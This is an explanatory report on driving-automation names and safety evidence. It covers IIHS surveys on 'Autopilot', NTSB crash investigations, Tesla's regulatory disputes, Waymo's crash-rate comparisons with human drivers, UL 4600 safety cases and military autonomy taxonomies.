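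According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33 percent or lower for each of the other names: Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the others.

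With 800 answers per name, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than five percentage points, so the 15-point gap on whether it is safe to take hands off the wheel is almost certainly real. Names made less difference to some other answers. Slides in IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) show that 68 percent thought it safe to talk to a passenger with Autopilot on, compared with 60 to 65 percent for the other names. The share who thought it safe to keep a foot away from the pedals was 37 percent for both Autopilot and Super Cruise.

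The survey measured beliefs, and few of the drivers had used such a system. Some may have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's product and answered from what they had heard about Tesla, so the name may explain only part of their answers. Teoh accepts that drivers cannot learn to use a system from its name, but argues that manufacturers should at least avoid misleading names.

The answers about Super Cruise suggest that names can also make people too cautious. It was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a warning, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet at least two-thirds of those asked, who could not tell from the names which system allowed this, did not think that letting go was safe.

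Giving drivers more information helps, but only partly. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with a similar system, after giving half of them a short lesson on the dashboard icons. Most of the untrained volunteers had trouble telling when lane-centring had switched itself off. Many of the trained volunteers could tell, but often could not explain why it had happened. With or without the lesson, most volunteers struggled to understand what the car was doing when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect.

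### Ten seconds on a Florida highway

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

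About twelve seconds before the crash, the driver set the cruise control to 69 miles an hour, 14 above the limit. He activated Autopilot 2.4 seconds later by switching on the automatic steering. Roughly two seconds after that, the car stopped detecting his hands on the wheel. A truck leaving a farm rolled past a stop sign and began to cross the highway in front of him. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Tesla told investigators that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic.

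The car did not warn him to hold the wheel either. It measured only whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, and at 69 miles an hour its first warning came after about 25 seconds, enough time for a car to cover almost half a mile.

The NTSB named two probable causes: the truck driver failed to give way, and the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. They also found that Tesla contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from driving and by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The manual said that Autopilot was for roads without cross traffic, but the software allowed it on any road with adequate lane markings, including this highway, which had 34 side roads and driveways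 in five miles.

In 2016, another Tesla on Autopilot had hit a crossing truck in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB then asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better. The other five replied with their plans, but Tesla had not formally answered by the time of the Delray Beach report. It had, however, made its warnings to drivers more frequent.

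In another investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that limits on operating conditions did not apply to Level 2 systems under J3016, because the driver decides where to use them. The 2021 edition of J3016 does list operating conditions as limited at Level 2. However, it leaves the driver to judge when a Level 2 system is appropriate, and only Level 3 and 4 systems are expected to enforce their own limits. Tesla was therefore able to base an argument against adding a safeguard on a vocabulary meant to clarify the driver's role.

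### How much the name explains

The word "Autopilot" probably did not mislead the man who died at Delray Beach. He had researched Teslas for several years before buying one, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He drove that road to work every day. He may have known what the manual said and still looked away, because the system had worked every other time. The NTSB's statement of causes does not mention the name "Autopilot".

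In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. The NTSB, which describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, again blamed overreliance, according to Collision Repair Mag. The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was speeding and was probably using a phone. Ford's monitoring system did not effectively keep either driver engaged. The name "BlueCruise" doesn't suggest that a car can drive itself, but describing the system as "hands-free" may encourage some drivers to relax.

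These cases make weak monitoring a better explanation than naming for the crashes the NTSB has investigated. They cannot show how often either one causes a crash, because the NTSB investigates only a few. They also don't show that names are harmless. In the earlier example, a driver who catches 98 misses in 100 instead of 99 leaves twice as many uncorrected. A name that makes drivers only slightly less attentive could therefore matter a great deal across millions of cars, even if no accident report listed it as a cause.

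NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that no performance standard exists for partial automation or for driver monitoring. Such a standard could list specific distractions, such as reading a phone held beside the wheel, and set a time within which the car must detect each one. It would also need a pass mark, like the one in ASTM's standard for drones that avoid other aircraft. Standards committees have been slow to go this far. One document on hands-free Level 2 systems, listed in Connected Automated Driving's catalogue, leaves out performance limits and testing. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB called on the federal government to set performance standards and on Ford to change BlueCruise. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, which discusses a 2018 Autopilot crash in California, also urges minimum requirements for how these systems interact with drivers.

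### Changing the machine or changing the words

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had told the NTSB that it had no plans to check whether manufacturers restrict their Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, but that it would act if it found a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA considered Autopilot's controls too weak to prevent misuse. Tesla added warnings and controls through a software update and kept the Autopilot name.

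In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not make such trips. Tesla replied that the DMV had known both names for years without objecting, and that the US Constitution protected its right to use them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

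After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the judge's finding but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently, and said it would suspend sales only if Tesla failed to deal with its use of "Autopilot" within 60 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026, it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, so it kept its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). According to Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026), Tesla dropped the Autopilot feature altogether in the United States and Canada.

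Tesla is nevertheless trying to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). The IIHS survey offers the DMV only partial support, since it asked drivers in general rather than Tesla's customers, and did not ask about "Full Self-Driving". Even when a phrase is clearly false, it can be hard to show whom it deceived, and customers' own lawsuits have run into a similar problem. In October 2026, an appeals court stopped Californian buyers from suing as a group (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court saw no proof that they had all read the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

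European regulators questioned the name "Full Self-Driving" while deciding whether to allow the system. The Dutch authority approved a more restrictive version in April 2026 and stated that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". Germany then called the name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). In October, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites.

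Tesla still calls the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), Tesla typically charges drivers 99 dollars a month for the system, which is central to chief executive Elon Musk's plan to recast the company as a robotics business. A name that exaggerates the system's abilities can help sell it, while the driver and other road users bear much of the risk if someone believes the name. Tesla gave up its preferred names when it stood to lose sales in California or approval in Europe, as one would expect if commercial incentives, rather than a lack of better words, had kept the names in use.

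SAE's J3016 offers better terms for driving automation. It advises against "self-driving" because some people use the term for a car with no driver and others for a car that does any part of the driving, which would include a car with cruise control. But companies don't have to adopt this vocabulary, and J3016 states that its use is "entirely voluntary".

Researchers do not yet know whether drivers pay more attention after a system's name changes. The American changes are a poor test because Tesla also changed the product, altering Autopilot's warnings in 2023 and withdrawing the feature in 2026. Comparing Europe with the United States would not settle the question either, because the two versions of Full Self-Driving differ. The best test would be within Europe, where the same drivers used the system under both names. Researchers could estimate the new name's effect if Tesla released figures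 on how often the car had to tell drivers to watch the road before and after October 2026, and had not changed the software in the meantime.

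## Driverless taxis: comparing a new system with human drivers

A driver who expects too much of Autopilot can still grab the wheel, but a driverless taxi, or robotaxi (Level 4 in SAE's terms), has nobody in the front seat to do that. The company therefore has to judge the risk correctly before it removes the driver. Human driving is the obvious baseline, and it kills so many people that a machine could be far from perfect and still be safer. For years, however, no company's cars had driven enough to show whether they were safer or more dangerous than human drivers, and during that time two companies had crashes that ended their driverless programmes.

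### Tempe and San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her.

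The safety driver had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little to stop them from becoming complacent.

No federal standard set out what Uber had to show before testing on public roads. According to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), the NTSB listed the need for such risk-management requirements among the safety issues in the case and asked the federal government to review test vehicles before they go on the road. The safety driver did have a duty to watch the road, but she neglected it, and Uber failed to make sure she carried it out.

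A required safety plan might have exposed that weakness. But psychologists had described the misuse of automation two decades earlier, so Uber didn't need a federal standard to know that people stop watching a machine that usually works. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", which points to the company's priorities at least as much as to a missing standard.

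By October 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running cars without safety drivers. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over. As it did so, it dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

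No performance standard required Cruise to show that its cars would locate an injured person before moving again. Better standards might have prevented one of its cars from dragging an injured person, but they would not have made Cruise more honest with its regulators, which was already its duty. California suspended Cruise's operations and accused it of lying about footage of the crash, according to a 2023 news report listed in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). State regulators also fined the company, and General Motors closed it in December 2024.

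### Why driving more miles settled so little

Uber and Cruise could not have proved their cars safe simply by driving them further. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet must travel without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. About 1.09 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so the chance of a death in any one mile is about 0.0000000109. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-failure bound at 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of miles. The fleet therefore needs to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death.

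A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, because it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The relative random error in a count of deaths is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percent needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Strictly speaking, every software update would restart the count.

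Researchers can learn much faster from injuries. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, therefore bases its comparisons on injuries and airbag deployments. Human drivers in the cities where it operates have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the same formula requires only about 800,000 miles without one.

### Matching the cars with the drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that NHTSA requires and human drivers' crashes from police records. Differences between the two sources could make either side look safer, so the company makes several adjustments to the comparison.

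Waymo first limits the data on human drivers to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the types of road its cars use. That excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles without a person at the wheel. It then counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. A Waymo that hits another car adds one vehicle to Waymo's total, but a crash between two human drivers adds two to theirs. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by human mileage would make a robotaxi that is as safe as human drivers look almost 80 percent more dangerous.

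The next step adjusts for location. Suppose people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi does 70 percent of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 4.8. A robotaxi with a rate of 3.5 would look worse than people against the 2.8 average but better against the 4.8 average. Waymo uses the second kind of average because it matches where its robotaxis drive.

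Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its results for those probably understate the difference.

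Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data don't give the time of day, so the comparison can't adjust for it. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence of how the taxis would perform in Boston in January. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crashes per mile are a better measure than crash counts, but that the comparison's reliability depends on the benchmark and on how closely the operating conditions match.

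### Results after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares how many crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number expected from the human benchmark over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
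|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

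The intervals are Poisson intervals calculated from the counts, with the human benchmark taken as exact. They therefore reflect chance but not mistakes in the matching.

The earlier peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found the same 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections after 56.7 million miles, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. The smallest reduction in the table is in rear-end crashes, which makes sense because a robotaxi controls its own braking but not the driver behind it.

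Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's record for IIHS, the insurers' research body. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to the human count. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and excluded those that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of these to the police, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymos without a human driver.

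Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024, give a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, though this difference could be due to chance.

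Teoh and colleagues' overall figure for injuries is very close to Waymo's 82 percent, but the two studies differ a good deal for individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. One reason is that Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use and adds unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. The fivefold difference between the human benchmarks is a concern, but Waymo does much better than human drivers by either method, with a reduction of 90 percent by its own and 76 percent by Teoh and colleagues'.

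### Deaths are still too few to count

Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes up to the end of 2024 therefore showed very little about whether its rate differed from theirs.

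At 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million, but its record is no longer free of deaths. Miller (2026) recounts in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit the line of cars. The Tesla killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The crash counts against Waymo because its statistics, like those for human drivers, include crashes regardless of fault.

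Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so at most three were fatal, provided that it obtained all the police reports. But even two fatal crashes against an expected six would be weak evidence of a lower rate of fatal crashes, because chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The large reduction in serious injuries still makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Those results support the same conclusion, but they depend on Waymo's own simulator.

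A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be injured, but a driverless taxi may be empty, which complicates comparisons of injury figures. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 66 percent of crashes injured someone when the vehicle was human-driven, compared with 28 percent for driverless vehicles overall and 44 percent for driverless vehicles with people inside. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles.

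Waymo replies that its count includes anyone hurt in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The similar reduction in airbag deployments is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction in injuries. Still, a car with nobody in it exposes fewer people to injury. That benefit matters to a city that wants to know how many people will be hurt, but it matters less to a passenger, who wants to know the risk in an occupied car. Nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate that risk.

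### Better than which driver?

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that it is far too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a robotaxi "safe", and distinguish how people drive on average from how well a person could drive.

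Waymo replies that it measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Waymo does cite a study of insurance claims, in which injury claims for its cars were 92 percent lower than for all cars and 90 percent lower than for recent models, which have better safety equipment. Old cars are therefore not the main reason for Waymo's advantage. Careful drivers may be harder to beat, but to do better than Waymo they would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

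The choice of baseline also affects how people judge a single crash. The NTSB is investigating one in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* argues, following Koopman, that a robotaxi may meet an average standard if it brakes faster than a typical person when a child runs into the road. It could still fail a professional standard, because a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared. A company that tests only reaction time will not detect that a car was approaching too fast.

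In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans tried to use professional drivers as the baseline. According to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), they reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Waymo had three such crashes nationwide and the New York fleet had 16. Miller points out that one of Waymo's three was the pile-up at the red light.

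The Hunter researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and in its definitions of such crashes. Even with perfect data, a count of three is so small that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. News coverage had nevertheless presented the analysis as a warning that robotaxis could cause more deaths. This is a fairly clear case of people overestimating a risk because their sources did not share a definition of serious injury. Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is still reasonable, and Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* continues to recommend it while calling Waymo's early record "encouraging".

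Public transport is an even tougher baseline. Streetsblog NYC (2026) calculates that robotaxis with 90 percent fewer deaths than ordinary cars would still have about 65 deaths per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with 30 for transit. Moving people from the subway into robotaxis would then increase deaths. However, the same figures imply about 650 deaths for ordinary cars, so each passenger mile that robotaxis take from cars would prevent almost 17 times as many deaths as a mile taken from transit would add. Total deaths would rise only if more than 94 percent of robotaxi passenger miles came from transit. If robotaxis cut deaths by only 20 percent, that threshold would fall to 21 percent. Whether drawing passengers from transit would raise total deaths therefore depends largely on the robotaxi death rate, which nobody can yet measure.

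### Safety cases and UL 4600

A company can collect crash statistics only after it has put its cars on the road, so it first needs some other reason to believe that the cars are safe enough. Waymo says that it uses a safety case to decide whether to deploy its cars, then uses the crash data to check whether the safety case was right.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles built around the safety case. According to Koopman and Widen, it has a broader scope than two older car standards. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 adds harm from a system that works as designed but has incomplete requirements or limited sensors. Under ISO 26262, companies tend to reduce the risk from each identified hazard to a reasonable level and then call the car safe, without adding up the risks. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding them up for the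 whole vehicle, and it also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

For the Cruise incident, a safety case might include the claim "after hitting a person, the car will not move until it knows where that person is". The company would need evidence, such as tests with dummies in front of, beside and beneath the car. A reviewer looking for defeaters would ask what happens when the dummy is too close for the cameras to see. UL 4600 includes long lists of prompts to make companies consider such unusual situations.

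UL 4600 has no fixed pass mark. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", which lets the company writing the safety case decide what counts as acceptable. This allows a careful company to adapt the argument to its cars and streets, but it also allows a careless one to set itself an easy target. UL 4600 is therefore more useful when an independent reviewer can reject the argument.

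### When a lower average is not enough

Waymo and Cruise promoted their cars mainly by comparing the cars' average risk with that of human drivers. Koopman and Widen object that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, 20 of them children getting off school buses. Robotaxis replace those drivers and injure 200 people a year, 40 of them children getting off school buses. Total injuries fall by 80 percent, but injuries to these children double, and neither they nor their parents agreed to the added risk.

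San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, including 11 around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this worrying, but they note that the Tenderloin is among the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. The concentration may therefore reflect where emergencies happen. Showing that robotaxis unfairly burden the district would require comparing the incidents with the number of emergency calls and robotaxi miles there.

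Crash data also leave out harm that robotaxis cause without crashing. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, Waymo's crash figures don't change. No one has definitively shown that any of the San Francisco incidents harmed a person, but crash statistics could not have detected such harm.

An average can also hide careless driving. The pedestrian in San Francisco would have counted as one injury crash even if the Cruise car had stayed still, so the dragging did not change the count. Koopman and Widen also cite a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. A human driver who did that would be breaking the law, however good the rest of their record. Similarly, NHTSA can order a recall over a dangerous pattern of behaviour without first asking whether the vehicle is safer than average.

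Waymo's results weaken the claim that risk is shifting to vulnerable people in general, since injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80 percent. The results don't rule out a shift in risk to smaller groups. Smart Cities Dive notes that people have seen Waymos pass stopped school buses, drive into flooded streets and impede emergency vehicles. The flood incidents also show why Koopman and Widen want any definition of safety to cover how a driverless car stays within its operating conditions.

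### The cost of waiting

Delaying the release of driverless cars can also harm people. A 2017 RAND study compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result, the study found that early release prevented more harm.

Suppose 8,000 people a year die in the share of driving that robotaxis could take over. Robotaxis that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 800 of them a year. If cars that are 90 percent safer will be ready in ten years either way, releasing the early cars now saves 8,000 lives in the meantime. If experience on the road makes the safer cars ready two years sooner, that saves another 12,800. However, if a scandal over the early cars keeps the safer ones off the road for two years, 14,400 more people would die, which exceeds the 8,000 saved by the early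 release.

Teoh and colleagues observe that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. RAND's argument therefore gives companies and regulators a reason to take Koopman and Widen's objections seriously, because a car that drags a pedestrian can also delay the deployment of safer cars. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can let a robotaxi with a good average safety record keep operating while requiring its owner to fix how it behaves around school buses, and withdraw it if the fix fails.

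A neurosurgeon quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars with a drug that works so well that doctors stop its trial early. The comparison is fair for Waymo's reduction in injuries, but it doesn't apply to other companies, just as a successful trial of one drug doesn't justify selling a rival's untested one.

Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*). Anyone who rejects Waymo's cars because they sometimes injure people, without asking how often human drivers do, is probably overestimating the cars' relative risk. People who live in snowy cities, or who are offered a ride by a company that publishes no mileage, have better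 reasons for doubt.

### One company's mileage

Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for these comparisons. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not how far their vehicles drive. In June 2025, it raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, which makes the reports more like police records. Teoh and colleagues want the agency to also require mileage by month and place, one identifiable main record per crash, and the injury scale that US police already use.

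Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository. But legislation remained stalled in Congress in July 2026. Waymo benefits from publishing its good record. Other companies are probably silent partly because they have nothing to gain from publishing a poor record, or have driven too few miles to show a good one. If reporting were mandatory, they could not choose to withhold their data.

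Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang did this for every company that files reports, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the written crash descriptions into standard types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Researchers cannot tell from these shares whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

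They also depend on how the companies describe crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of them from the descriptions. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing of events, which influenced the model despite instructions to use only the points of contact.

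## Military autonomous systems: requirements that engineers can test

Waymo designs, tests and operates its own taxis, so the people who know what a taxi must do work for the same company as the people who build it. Armed forces usually divide this work among several groups. A commander describes a need, a purchasing office turns it into requirements, a company's engineers build something to meet them, and government testers check the result. Each group learns what the others want largely from documents, so each can interpret an undefined word differently.

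Suppose a commander wants a fighter pilot to have more missiles than one aircraft can carry. He asks for an autonomous aircraft to fly alongside, imagining something like an experienced wingman. The purchasing office writes "the aircraft shall operate autonomously". The engineers take this to mean an autopilot that can follow a route and hold formation. The testers see the aircraft fly a route without a pilot and pass it. It meets the requirement as written, but in combat it flies straight on when an enemy turns towards it. Another commander might refuse the same aircraft because he takes "autonomous" to mean that it picks its own targets, which it doesn't.

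*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, reports on 20 interviews with people from Britain's defence ministry and industry. Most interviewees knew particular naval weapons in detail but confused automated functions with autonomous ones.

### An aircraft to fly beside a fighter

The best-known attempt to standardize the vocabulary for uncrewed aircraft is *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), published by the Mitchell Institute, the think tank of the US Air Force Association. It criticizes people for treating autonomy as a magic solution to hard problems. The Defense Department's own scheme did not help, because it sorted these aircraft mainly by weight, altitude and speed.

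Penney and colleagues argue that requirements officers who do not understand autonomy will ask for too much or too little, and that either mistake will delay an aircraft and raise its cost. Pilots will then resist using the aircraft beside them if they cannot predict what it will do. Penney and colleagues propose describing an aircraft by the tasks a combat pilot performs and giving each task a level from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 are low, partial and full automation, level 4 is semi-autonomous and level 5 is autonomous. They apply the levels to a "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries extra weapons for a crewed fighter.

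| Task | What the missile truck must do | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Take off, fly and land without a remote pilot | 3 to 5 |
| Navigating | Hold its place in formation without hitting anything | 3 to 5 |
| Mission | Fire the weapon the lead pilot chooses, at the chosen target and time | 1 to 3 |
| Teaming | Exchange data with the lead pilot | At least 2 |

Setting a separate autonomy level for each task makes it harder to demand autonomy everywhere. An aircraft used as a missile truck may need to fly itself well but needs to make almost no decisions about weapons. If companies reply that level 4 is years away for one task, the buyer can accept a lower level for that task and keep the rest of the design.

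The largest step is from level 3 to level 4. A level 3 aircraft follows fixed rules, so it may fly straight on and become a target if an enemy turns in a way the programmers did not foresee. A level 4 aircraft can start its own turn early or choose another tactic, but it may not respond the same way twice. Pilots might prefer level 3 because they can predict it, even where level 4 would fight better.

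The scheme is difficult to use as a common language because other scales use the same words differently. "Full automation" is level 3 here but Level 5 in SAE's scale for cars. At level 5 of the Mitchell Institute's scale, the aircraft can still propose a plan for its human lead to approve, but at level 5 of the scale proposed by Spayne and colleagues, no human can override the machine. A request for "level 5" is therefore ambiguous unless the buyer names the scale.

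Penney and colleagues make an argument but do not measure an effect. They do not trace any failed purchase to a bad definition, or compare projects that shared a vocabulary with projects that did not. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unclear Definitions Risk to Success in Fielding Autonomous Aircraft*, Penney said that people across the defence community always named lack of trust as the main risk. This is useful evidence of their concerns, but pilots may distrust a new aircraft because it has not yet flown safely beside them, and shared definitions would not change that. The Mitchell Institute also considers these aircraft essential, so it has reason to treat reluctance as an obstacle to overcome.

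### Autonomy one function at a time

The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation in the European Union, also wants to describe autonomy task by task instead of giving a whole machine one label, an approach it calls "autonomy as a function". A system might be fully autonomous for one task and supervised for another, and the description would also cover its capabilities, limitations and operating environment. The agency intends the taxonomy for both civilian and military systems on land, at sea and in the air, so the agency cannot rely on a fighter pilot's tasks the way the Mitchell Institute does.

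Weapons show why the functions need separate descriptions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares precision-guided munitions with a South Korean sentry gun. Some munitions steer and detonate themselves, but a person picks the target. The sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself. "Partly autonomous" would fit both weapons but hide the difference that matters most to people nearby, which is what each weapon does without a person.

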